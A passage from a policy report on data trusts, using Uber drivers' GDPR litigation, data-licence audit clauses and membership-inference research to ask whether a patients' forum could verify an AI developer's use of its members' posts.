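Uber did not comply fully with the April ruling. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties over the automated dismissal of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Each further day of non-compliance would cost another €4,000, Eurofound reports. At that rate a full year would cost €1.46 million, and a company of Uber's size could decide that keeping an algorithm secret was worth more. A trust that wins an order against a large developer should therefore ask for a much higher daily penalty.

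The appeal left the drivers with a right to explanations and to data about themselves, but no right to examine the software to check whether the explanations were accurate.

### Studying an algorithm through its users' records

Worker Info Exchange found a partial way around this by working with University of Oxford researchers on *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), which analysed records of 1.5 million trips by 258 UK drivers. The researchers compared drivers' pay before and after Uber introduced dynamic pay, in which an algorithm sets the price of each trip in advance instead of basing it on time and distance. They found that 82% of drivers earned less afterwards, and that Uber's commission, once a flat 25%, often exceeded half the fare, according to Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber's algorithmic pay systems*.

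This was a kind of audit, and the researchers didn't need Uber to give them access. One driver's records could show that his pay had fallen, but he might have worked worse hours. With records from hundreds of drivers, the researchers could look for a shared pattern. However, the drivers were volunteers who may have been unhappier with their pay than most, and trip records can't show which data Uber used to train the algorithm.

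### The class action of September 2026

On 2 September 2026 WIE International, a Dutch foundation that Farrar also directs, filed a class action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. It concerns about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, according to the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the writ, defines them as everyone who has driven at least one Uber trip in any of seven countries since 1 December 2020. It makes three main allegations:

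- Uber's software sets pay and allocates trips without human involvement, which the GDPR forbids for decisions this important.
- Uber trained its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis, and told the drivers too little about it.
- Uber sent drivers' data to the United States without proper safeguards from August 2021 to November 2023.

The second allegation is the most relevant to AI developers. WIE International wants the court to order Uber to destroy the personal data it has processed for its pay and allocation models, including for machine learning. In the extract, WIE International does not separately ask for the models to be destroyed. If it wins, Uber could argue that it only has to delete stored records, and the court might then have to decide whether the trained models contain personal data. The Hamburg authority and the European Data Protection Board disagree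 on that question.

WIE International also claims a share of Uber's gains, arguing that Uber could not have developed its algorithms without the unlawful use of drivers' data. Dutch law allows a judge to base damages on the wrongdoer's profit. The result could somewhat resemble the rule that a disloyal trustee must hand over his profits, although Uber was never the drivers' trustee. Such a claim would interest the forum's members because their losses are hard to measure, but they would probably still have to show some harm.

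WIE International relies on estimates of lost pay that it commissioned from the economic consultancy Oxera, based on trip data from access requests. Oxera's preliminary finding is that dynamic pay left 66.7% of the UK drivers in its data worse off, by an average of £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% were worse off, by an average of €7,508. The other 52% did not lose money, and some may have gained. Because the foundation claims to act for all the drivers, it will have to deal with this difference if Uber offers to change its pay system as part of a settlement.

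The Irish Examiner reports that Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations, though its spokesperson said the company had not yet seen the claim. Uber said it did not adjust trip prices to individual drivers' behaviour, or use their history of accepting and refusing trips to personalise pay. It said fares depended on real-time information about the trip, such as its length and destination. Even if this is true of how the software sets fares today, it does not show what data Uber used to develop the software. Trip records alone could not show that either, so WIE International will probably need evidence from inside the company.

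A ruling is a long way off. Dutch courts first pause a class action for three months so that other organisations can file competing claims, and then decide preliminary questions such as jurisdiction, according to Legal 500's *The Netherlands Class Actions*. PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that also helps drivers obtain their data, has been preparing its own class action and may file a competing claim.

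### What did the drivers sign?

Drivers in the Netherlands generally belong to such a class unless they opt out, but those abroad normally have to opt in. WIE International therefore recruits drivers and asks them to sign its *Participation Agreement*. The organisers were aiming for 100,000 signatures, according to TaxiPoint's *Workers group looking for 100,000 Uber driver signatures*.

The agreement is a mandate and a power of attorney, not a trust deed. It lets WIE International negotiate with Uber, sue it and settle. It also lets WIE International exercise a driver's rights under Articles 77, 78, 79, 80 and 82 GDPR, which are essentially the rights to complain, sue and claim compensation that Article 80(1) lets people hand to a non-profit.

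The agreement does not mention access, erasure, objection or portability. Worker Info Exchange International's website for the claim, *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, indicates that a driver who wants the organisation to send an access request has to give it another mandate. The organisation that came closest to building a data trust thus uses one document to obtain information and another to sue. The forum's trustees would need both documents and should make sure members understand which one they are signing.

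Some of the terms would suit the forum well. The agreement does not end if a driver dies or comes under guardianship, whereas an ordinary English mandate would. Other terms favour WIE International:

- It chooses its own strategy, in what it considers to be the drivers' best interests.
- It can change the agreement on its own, although a driver whom the change materially disadvantages may leave.
- It can transfer the agreement to someone else without asking the driver.
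- Drivers give up claims against it, its advisers and its funder, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

A driver who lost out because WIE International was merely careless would therefore have no claim. English trust deeds often contain similar clauses, so this is closer to trust law than it looks. But a trustee would also owe a duty not to profit from the role, which the agreement does not include. It reads more like a contract for a lawsuit than a long-term arrangement for looking after people's data.

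### Who paid?

Innsworth Capital, a company that invests in lawsuits, is funding the class action. Drivers pay nothing if they lose. If they win, Innsworth recovers its costs and receives a success fee of up to 25% of each driver's compensation, or 22.5% for members of a union or similar organisation. WIE International will try to make Uber pay both sums. If that fails, both are deducted from the drivers' compensation. A driver awarded €1,000 could then lose €250 to the fee and more to Innsworth's costs, which the agreement does not cap.

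Drivers could leave freely before WIE International filed the case. Anyone who leaves now still owes the fee and a share of the costs if they later receive compensation from the case. This rule is understandable, because an investor would hesitate to fund a case if drivers could wait for a win and then leave with all the money. A similar rule in a data trust would fit poorly with the idea that members can move to another trust whenever they like.

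The earlier work depended on grants. Since 2019, the Digital Freedom Fund, which supports digital rights cases, has awarded Worker Info Exchange four grants totalling €187,251 for legal research and for litigation in Amsterdam. Investors have little reason to pay for access cases or an audit like the forum's, since neither produces compensation to share. A funder might push the trustees towards whatever paid best.

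### The fine that began with 170 drivers

A separate campaign in France produced a much larger financial penalty. Brahim Ben Ali, an Uber driver from near Lille, asked Uber for his data because he could not understand why other drivers earned more. He told Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland* that Uber refused or sent only part of it. After he helped organise protests in 2019, Uber disconnected him from the platform without explanation. He later worked with PersonalData.IO to find out how Uber's system operated.

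In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's announcement, lists three fines:

| Date | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | €10 million | Failing to inform drivers properly |
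| July 2024 | €290 million | Transferring data outside the EU |
| August 2026 | €824,990,000 | Suspending or removing drivers by software alone |

Uber calls the latest fine disproportionate and intends to appeal, according to Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations, and says that few people were affected and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That number covers only low ratings in a single year, whereas the case concerns events from 2018 to 2022 and includes temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. But courts often reduce large fines, so Uber may end up paying less.

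The complaint is good evidence that a regulator can act without thousands of complainants. But the case took six years, and the fines go to the Dutch state, so the drivers still need a lawsuit to get any money. WIE International's allegation about data transfers covers the same conduct as the €290 million fine, which suggests that a trust could use a regulator's findings in its own later claim.

### The wider record

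Pooling access requests has also helped people who had no plans to sue. For *Collectively exercising the right of access* (2018), Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten worked with a group of Dutch citizens who sent more than a hundred access requests to organisations and shared the replies. Many organisations did not answer as the law required, and the participants generally did not feel that they had learned how their data was used. Comparing replies was more useful, because someone who receives two pages from one company may think this is normal until she sees that a competitor sent another person thirty pages.

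Projects that call themselves data trusts have mostly had aims other than auditing AI models. In 2021, GPAI surveyed 45 people working on data trusts or similar projects and chose three organisations as case studies. Driver's Seat was a cooperative that analysed gig drivers' data to help them earn more. Open Humans let people share personal data for research and education, and MIDATA did so for medical studies. The Open Data Institute's 2019 pilots covered food waste, wildlife poaching and city transport. In 2020, Sidewalk Labs abandoned its Toronto project, including the civic data trust.

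The Data Trusts Initiative later funded three pilots of its own, for families in a Scottish birth study, residents of the Devon town of Brixham, and patients' GP records. There seems to be no public count of how many of these and the earlier projects still operate. None of them appears to have audited an AI developer's model. This is not very surprising, because most of them set out to make data available to researchers or companies on fair terms. Their job was to look after data that members gave them, so they had no reason to learn how to investigate a company that already had it.

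### Would the drivers' methods work against an AI developer?

Several of the arguments that worked for Uber's drivers are weaker against a developer that scraped the forum. Uber knows its drivers by name, pays them and keeps records of every trip, but the developer has no such relationship with the people who wrote on the forum.

| | Uber's drivers | The forum's members |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company identify them? | Yes, from their accounts | Only if it kept usernames or the trust supplies details |
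| How did it get the data? | From the drivers as they worked | From public pages or another company |
| Does software make important decisions about them? | Yes, according to the courts and the regulator | No, so they have no right to an explanation |
| Can they show a financial loss? | Often, from their pay records | Rarely |
| What do they learn from an access request? | Trip records and scores they may never have seen | Mostly posts they wrote themselves |

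The problem in the fourth row may be the most serious for a trust that needs outside funding. Innsworth can estimate what a successful claim for lost pay would be worth, but it could hardly estimate the value of a claim about 20,000 tokens from each of 100,000 patients.

The rejection of the abuse argument applies much better to the forum. The Amsterdam court's reasoning did not depend on the applicants being workers, and *Brillen Rottler* still requires a company to prove abusive intent. The forum's trustees could therefore say openly that they are building a data trust, though they would be less safe doing so under the Commission's proposed purpose test.

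A court ruling on Uber's use of drivers' data for training would also be valuable, but a judgment against Uber would not decide whether a developer could train a general model on public posts. Uber's drivers gave it data in order to work, and the question in their case is whether Uber could reuse that data to develop algorithms that set their pay.

The forum's trustees could also copy the practice of comparing records. A crawler normally copies a whole page at once, so a developer that holds one member's post from a discussion probably collected the replies as well. If the developer gives four members their posts from the same page and tells a fifth that it has nothing of hers, the trustees could send it the page address and ask what happened to the missing post. The explanation may be innocent, such as a filter that removed the post or a username the developer could not match. This check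 would probably catch a developer that had searched carelessly, but it would not catch one that gave every member the same false answer.

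## Could a trust bargain for audit access by withholding data?

The drivers relied on legal rights and lawsuits, which have not yet got them an inspection of Uber's systems. A trust that controls data developers want could try bargaining instead, by supplying the data only to developers that accept an audit.

### A public trust for training data

In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose the most ambitious version of this idea. They argue that one person who withholds her data has no bargaining power, because a few data points make no real difference to a model. They would therefore put most of the data under a national public trust. The trust would scrape the internet itself, add data from users of large platforms and from the workers who rate models' answers, and license all this to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. It could also make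 audits a condition of the licence.

Developers can already scrape the web for nothing, so they would need a reason to come to the trust. Chan and colleagues consider a ban on scraping infeasible, partly because researchers and archivists scrape too. They suggest three other incentives:

- a law requiring the trust's authorisation for commercial training on scraped data;
- a label for developers that comply, similar to Fair Trade;
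- better data, which experts have cleaned and documented and which carries less legal risk.

A developer that joined would promise to train only on the trust's data. To check this, the trust would plant secret examples in the data and see whether the model had learned them, rerun parts of the training, and compare the released model with the one it had checked. Chan and colleagues admit that these methods are expensive and unproven.

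A trust that controlled most of the text developers train on could demand almost any terms, including an audit. But nearly all of its power would come from the state, because a developer that can lawfully scrape the web loses little by ignoring the trust. The trustees would also act for the general public, so the forum's members could not count on them to investigate one website.

### What does a refusal need in order to work?

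The forum's trustees have no such law behind them. For their refusal to worry a developer, three things must be true:

- the developer does not already have the data;
- the trustees can keep it from the developer;
- the developer can't get something nearly as good elsewhere.

The forum's old posts fail the first two tests because they have been on public pages for up to fifteen years. Whether they pass the third depends on what the developer wants them for.

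### How much would a model lose without the forum?

Researchers predict a model's error with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training corpus. The first term is the error that would remain however large the model and corpus became. Removing the forum changes only the last term.

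Removing the forum's 2 billion tokens from a corpus of 15 trillion raises the last term from 0.0839884 to 0.0839915. The predicted error therefore rises by about 3 millionths, from a total of roughly 1.8 for a large model. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refits the formula, and its constants give a rise about half as large. Both calculations apply the formula to a far larger corpus than any in the original experiments, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the effect would have to be thousands of times larger for a developer to notice it. Even losing half the corpus would raise the predicted error by only about 1%.

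If the trustees threatened to withhold the posts, the developer's easiest response would be to agree and delete the forum from its corpus. Members who only wanted their posts out would be pleased, but without an audit they couldn't confirm that the developer had deleted them.

However, the formula is misleading for rare material because it averages the error over all kinds of text. Suppose 40 million of the forum's tokens concern one rare metabolic disease, and the rest of the web has only 10 million on it. Removing the forum would remove 80% of the available text about the disease. Suppose this raises the model's error on tokens about the disease from 1.8 to 2.8, and that these make up one in every million tokens used to test the model. The average error would rise by only one millionth, but the model would typically give the right token little more than a third of the probability it gave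 before, which is a serious loss for anyone asking about the disease.

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between general and specialised knowledge. They removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025 from a large web corpus, which reduced its tokens by 8%, and trained small models (1.5 billion weights) on each version. Models trained with those sites averaged 42.5% on tests of general knowledge, and models trained without them averaged 42.8%. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6%.

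Medical sites made more difference. Fan and colleagues continued training a model that had already trained on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, both with and without the blocked medical sites. Including them raised its score on questions from biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science facts from 44.5% to 46.9%. After a much shorter training run, the same addition had slightly lowered the first score and slightly raised the second.

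These gains are modest, and the blocked sites were mostly publishers rather than patient forums. The experiment also can't show whether the gap would grow or shrink in a model hundreds of times larger. But it suggests the trustees should look for a developer that wants to sell a medical product, since one that sells a general chatbot could easily do without the trust's data.

### What weakens a refusal?

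Deleting the posts from the forum now would not remove the copies. Common Crawl follows a website's crawler instructions only as they stand at the time of each crawl, so its archive still holds pages whose owners objected later. When the Swiss AI Initiative built the model described in *Apertus* (2025), it removed older pages from sites that had since blocked AI crawlers. Other developers could do the same, but the forum's trustees cannot require them to.

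Text also spreads to other sites. After Fan and colleagues removed the blocked sites, 0.267% of the remaining documents still shared a long passage with New York Times articles, down from 0.354%. Many of these documents were republished articles. Patients' posts probably spread less than newspaper articles, but members quote each other, and other sites copy popular threads.

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) explains that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero unless someone restricts the supply. The trustees would therefore have to prevent every member and customer from leaking the data. A single customer that passed it on could ruin the trustees' bargaining position with all the others.

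Synthetic data, which is generated by models, is another substitute. Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that it could reduce a trust's bargaining power, and gave this as a reason to set one up early. Developers now use it routinely, and it works well for mathematics and code, where software can check the answers. But models cannot reliably generate data on how a new drug affects people with a rare disease. A developer needs observations of real patients for that, though it might get them from a hospital instead of the forum.

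Members may also defect. A developer that wants accounts of one drug's side effects might learn most of what it needs from the first thousand, so it could pay a thousand members and ignore the other 99,000. The trustees could not stop those members, because they can revoke their mandates. Many members will also describe their symptoms to a chatbot, which may give its developer fresher and more detailed information than they posted on the forum. And some will want chatbots to answer questions about their illness better. If the trustees' refusal made chatbots worse at answering questions about lithium, patients who take it would be the first to suffer.

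Finally, the law often lets developers train without anyone's agreement. Besides the legitimate interests basis in data protection law, EU copyright law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends this rule because it spares developers from having to license every item. He also acknowledges that easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He argues that an opt-out should be standardised and machine-readable to be effective. In practice, this usually means an instruction in the website's code, which is controlled by the forum's owner rather than its members.

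### What strengthens it?

The trustees' best asset would be unpublished data. Suppose 5,000 members kept dated diaries of their doses, symptoms and blood tests and gave the trust their explicit consent to license them. A developer could not scrape these diaries, and a synthetic version would be a poor substitute. Companies do pay for private records. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) discusses Google's proposal to buy Spirit Airlines' internal business data for $10 million, partly because the data could be useful for training AI. Brown's main point is that removing names from such records does not stop a model from learning what the company knows. When the trustees license the diaries, they should remember that a model could likewise learn how members manage their illness even with the names removed.

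New posts are less valuable than private diaries but easier to supply. The forum's owner could put new discussions behind a login, block crawlers and let the trust license access. This would make the forum harder to find for newly diagnosed people, who often discover such forums through a search engine. As a compromise, the owner could leave general advice public and close only the sections where members describe their own cases.

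Joint action helps most when it controls the supply of future data. People have tried "data strikes", in which they delete or withhold their data to put pressure on a company. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, reports that fan fiction writers have taken down public work. In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes against recommendation systems and found that they could be effective. But those systems need current data on their users' tastes, whereas a language model that has already learned from a story does not need the story again.

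Hollywood's unions were in a better position because studios needed their members' future scripts and performances. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) reports that the Writers Guild's 2023 agreement bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay, and that actors negotiated consent and payment for digital replicas of themselves. Publishers are now organising too. The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist joined a coalition called SPUR in October 2026, bringing it to more than 80 members in over 20 countries, according to The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026).

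Several patients' forums could likewise refuse together, but they would need legal advice first. Vincent and colleagues regard competition law as perhaps the most basic obstacle to collective bargaining over data, because a court might treat a joint refusal as a cartel. They want regulators to declare such alliances lawful. Agreeing to insist on audits is probably safer than agreeing on prices, but it could still create legal problems if the forums sell licences.

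The right to object adds legal force to a refusal, at least for future training, but a developer can comply with an objection without allowing an audit. As with access requests, the trustees should not offer to withdraw objections in return for an audit.

Reputational pressure may work better. A company that sells AI to hospitals would not want to explain why it refused to let patients check how it had used their posts. The trustees therefore have some influence over a developer preparing to launch a medical product, but very little over one whose customers will never hear of the dispute.

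### Do data licences contain audit clauses?

Most AI licences are confidential, so it is hard to know how many let the licensor inspect anything. Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 deals with publishers and discusses them in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), says recent deals concern training less often than earlier ones did. More of the business now concerns the use of articles in chatbots' answers.

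Stim, a Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, has published the main terms of a licence that does cover training. It signed the first agreement in September 2025, with a Stockholm start-up called Songfox, on behalf of 100,000 artists, Euronews (2025) reports. Stim's *License for AI services* includes two terms that the forum's trustees could adapt:

- The developer must get a new licence if it retrains the model or trains it further.
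- The developer must use an outside company, approved by the licensor, to analyse which works influenced each piece of generated music and how much. Stim receives the analyses.

The first would give the trustees a regular opportunity to renegotiate. The second gives someone other than the developer a permanent role in checking, which is rare and valuable. CISAC's *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, an announcement from the international body for such societies, describes the revenues as "auditable in real time". But this audit determines who should be paid for the model's output. The published terms do not mention a search of the training corpus, so the audit would not reveal whether Songfox had also trained on music it never licensed.

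News publishers are mostly asking for records of how AI products use their articles. Under SPUR's new standard, AI companies would track when they retrieve or cite news content (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). Yahoo became the first customer of a collective licence that allocates money according to how much an AI product uses each publisher's content and whether it credits the publisher (Deck, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*). Such payments require usage records, which an auditor could check, but a patient could not use them to find out whether an old post was in a corpus. Publishers have trouble getting even these records, because AI companies can often obtain their articles faster through scraping services than by negotiating (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard,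 invites tech firms to advisory board*).

A lawsuit over legal data shows why a licensor might want to inspect how a model was trained. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its database to Alexi on terms that prohibited commercial and competing uses. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes Fastcase's allegation that Alexi used the database to train and run a competing AI product without telling Fastcase. A licensor that can see only its contract and the finished product will struggle to find out whether such an allegation is true.

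### A clause the trustees could use

Suppose a developer wants the members' diaries for a medical assistant. In exchange, the trustees could ask for the following promises:

1. *Scope.* The auditor may examine the training corpus, code, logs and model as far as necessary to establish whether the developer used members' posts or diaries, whether it honoured their deletion requests, and whether the model reveals their health details. This includes posts that the developer got from anyone else, before or after signing.
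2. *Trigger.* The trustees may order one audit a year, one before each major release that uses the diaries, and another whenever they have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The developer must give the auditor access within five working days.
3. *Auditor.* The trustees choose from three firms that both sides approved when they signed. The firm must not have worked for the developer or a competitor in the previous two years.
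4. *Method.* The auditor works on the developer's own systems, decides what to search and may question staff. From the day of signing, the developer keeps its training logs and a tamper-evident record of each version of the corpus.
5. *Reporting.* The auditor gives the trustees a written answer to each question, with its reasons and remaining doubts. The developer may ask the auditor to leave out a trade secret, but may not change a finding. The trustees may publish the answers.
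6. *Refusal.* If the developer refuses or obstructs an audit, it loses the licence, stops using the diaries in training, withdraws the medical assistant until the audit is complete, and pays a fixed sum.

The developer would probably resist the first item most. An ordinary audit clause covers only the data the licensor supplied, which here would be the diaries, not the fifteen years of posts that worry the members. The trustees should be willing to accept a lower fee, or none, in return for the wider scope. They should also read the licence's definitions carefully, because if "licensed data" is defined to exclude any model trained on it, the auditor would have no right to test the model.

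The notice period also matters, because a developer with thirty days to prepare for an audit could use that time to remove evidence of problems. Five days' notice is less convenient for honest engineers, but the record-keeping in the fourth item should make the visit shorter.

The fixed sum must be set carefully because courts may refuse to enforce it if they consider it a penalty. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, even though the overstay had cost the company nothing. The company had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free, and the charge was not out of proportion to that interest. The trustees could similarly argue that members have a legitimate interest in an audit even if a refusal costs them no money. Irish courts still apply an older, stricter test, so a trust based in Ireland should consider choosing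 English law for the contract.

A trust may have a separate body license the diaries, to keep sales apart from access requests. In that case, the trustee should sign the contract too so that it can enforce the audit itself. The contract should also require the developer to get the same promises from any company that receives the diaries or buys the model from it.

Even a perfect clause binds only the developer that signs it. If ten developers have copied the forum and one wants the diaries, the trustees can audit only that one. The developers most willing to sign will often be those with the least to hide, and a developer that suspects it mishandled the posts can avoid an audit by doing without the diaries.

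## What could the trust's auditor prove about training data?

A developer that refuses to sign an audit clause still sells access to its model, so the trust's auditor can test the model from outside. Such tests can give good evidence that the developer trained on a large collection of posts, if the trust prepared for the test before publishing the posts. They are much worse at showing whether the developer used one particular member's posts. An auditor with access to the developer's systems could look the posts up, but would then have to establish that the developer had shown everything.

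### How membership inference works

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To test a post, the auditor feeds it to the model and records the probability assigned to each token in the post. Training on a post raises these probabilities, so an unusually high average suggests that the post was in the corpus. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced this kind of test for models that sort records into categories. One of its datasets came from hospital discharges, where being in the data at all reveals something about a patient.

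Almost any model gives high probabilities to predictable text such as "has anyone else had this side effect?", whatever its training data. Better tests therefore compare the developer's model with a reference model, a similar model trained without the post. If the developer's model gives the post much higher probabilities, predictable wording is unlikely to be the reason.

### Why early successes were overstated

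To find out how well a test works, researchers need some texts that were in the corpus and some that were not. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles written before 2017 for the first group and articles written since the start of 2023 for the second. Several tests did well on it. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Debeshee Das and colleagues then built a simple classifier that used only an article's words, without consulting the model, and it did far better than any of the tests. It identified 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones. High scores on this benchmark could therefore come from the age of the articles rather than anything the model had learned.

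*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) had already found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings, on models with up to 12 billion weights. Wang and colleagues then built a fairer benchmark, using copies of open models saved partway through training. Developers shuffle their data before training, so text used just before a copy was saved should resemble text used just after. On models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, none of the six published tests did significantly better than chance at telling the two apart.

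The forum's auditor could easily repeat the early mistake. Posts written after the model's training mention newer drugs, so comparing them with older posts might detect a change in prescriptions.

### The best results so far

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used far more computing power in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training over 4,000 reference models with up to a billion weights. A common score for such a test is how often it ranks a text from the corpus above one from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. Under typical training conditions, their best result was 70%, and the result for the largest model was only 55%.

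In the same study, the texts that were easiest to identify as training data were not easy to extract. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were in the training data, but getting the model to reproduce even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts. The auditor will therefore need one test for whether the developer used a post and another for whether the model reveals it.

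Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The original developer had already published the model from its own run on the same data without the insertions, and this model was a nearly perfect reference.

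| Reference model | How often the test ranks an inserted document above one left out |
|---|---|
| None | 57% at best |
| The public version from before this stage | 60% |
| A run on the same data in a different order | 75% |
| The same run without the insertions | 77% |

Even with the best reference model, the main test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A refined version detected 8.8%.

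Some detailed results are more encouraging for a forum. The main test caught 52% of posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, when the researchers set a separate threshold for those posts. Repetition also raised the share caught, which for scientific papers went from 6% after one appearance to 41% after four and 79% after eight. Posts that other sites have copied are therefore good candidates for testing. On average, 89% of the effect remained after the model was turned into a chatbot.

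But no outsider could obtain that reference model for a commercial system, and some commercial systems don't reveal token probabilities. The results for a much larger model are also hard to predict. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to test if the amount of training data stayed the same, but not if it grew with the model.

### What would a flag tell one member?

Suppose the corpus contains posts by 30,000 of the forum's 100,000 members, and a test flags 5% of those members and 1% of the rest. It flags 1,500 members correctly and 700 wrongly. A flagged member therefore has about a 68% chance that her posts are in the corpus, up from 30% before the test. An unflagged member has a 29% chance, so she has learned almost nothing.

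The 68% also depends on how many members' posts are in the corpus, which the trustees don't know. If the corpus contained posts by only 1,000 members, the same test would flag 50 people correctly and 990 wrongly, so the chance that a flagged member's posts were in the corpus would be about 5%.

A developer could attack the result in other ways. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag data that closely resembles the training data but wasn't part of it. A developer could demonstrate this in court to discredit the auditor. It could happen with posts from a patients' forum, where many people describe the same drug in nearly the same words. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, conclude that these tests are not sufficient evidence on their own, because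 they work much less well if the developer paraphrased the text before training.

### What pooling adds

The trustees can get much stronger evidence if they ask about the whole group. Suppose each member writes a new record of her illness. The trust publishes the records of 50,000 members, chosen at random, and withholds those of the other 50,000. A model that has trained on none of them should give both groups about the same average score, because only chance separates them. Suppose the published records score higher by 0.02 standard deviations, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of individual scores. If the records are independent of each other:

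z = 0.02 / √(1/50,000 + 1/50,000) ≈ 3.2

The z-score is the difference divided by the amount two such averages typically differ by chance. A z-score of 3.2 or more would arise by chance about once in 1,300 tests.

A shift of 0.02 standard deviations is realistic, though too small to be useful for judging one record. The simplest test in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, which used no reference model, ranked inserted documents higher only 51.9% of the time. If scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a shift of about 0.07 standard deviations. If only 30% of the published records were in the corpus, the average shift would be about 0.02.

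The z-score depends heavily on the trust's size. With 5,000 records instead of 100,000, the same shift gives a z-score of only 0.7 instead of 3.2. The z-score also falls if the records aren't independent. If members reply to one another, the trust would have to publish or withhold whole discussions. With ten members in each discussion and a correlation of 0.1 between their scores, the z-score for 100,000 records would fall from 3.2 to 2.3.

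A newly diagnosed patient might need one of the withheld records. The trust could let people read these records after logging in, although a single leak to a public site would weaken the comparison. A positive result also wouldn't identify the members whose records were used, or show whether the developer took them from the forum or from a site that had copied them.

### Why this can't be done with old posts

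Nobody withheld a random half of the forum's existing posts, so any comparison group the auditor assembles now will differ in some other way. New posts mention new drugs, unpublished drafts are less polished, and people delete the posts that embarrass them.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better tests would not solve this. To show that a score is suspicious, the auditor has to know what score the same model would have given if it had been trained without the post. Nobody outside the company can train that model. In their example, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list that also includes "Leo Osborne". A model never trained on her books would still give higher probabilities to sentences about Harry Potter than to sentences about Leo Osborne, because so many other pages mention Harry. Choosing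 at random is therefore not enough if other people write about the published version. The same problem can arise in a trust because members quote each other, though few patients' records will become that famous.

*Dataset inference* is an attempt to test existing collections anyway. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) proposes that a trusted arbiter test a whole collection by comparing it with similar text that the developer never had. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training 80% of the time with their best reference model, while it took 87 pairs with the earlier public version. But the two sets of text have to be similar. When they compared 13 scientific papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly reported training on the papers more than 99.9% of the time.

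Fair comparison text is hard to find, even from the same writer. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) found detectable differences between two sets of blog posts by one author. It proposes generating the comparison text with a model, but notes that generated text may also differ from the original. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that works without token probabilities, by training the model further on part of the collection and measuring how its replies change. The method still needs a comparison set that the model has never seen.

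For old posts, dataset inference is probably good enough to help the trustees decide which developer to complain about, but not to prove the complaint. Extraction would be better proof. Zhang and colleagues accept that a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance, so this evidence needs no comparison group. But extraction only works for posts the model has memorised.

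### Planting marker texts

Map-makers used to draw fictitious streets so that they could recognise copies of their maps. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to training data by adding specially written sequences to a document. The forum's trustees could generate 1,000 random strings, choose one at random and hide it in the forum's pages. Later, the auditor would rank all 1,000 by the probability the model assigns them. If the model has not trained on the hidden string, that string has a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten. The auditor can calculate this error rate without knowing anything about the corpus, which is why Zhang and colleagues consider the method sound.

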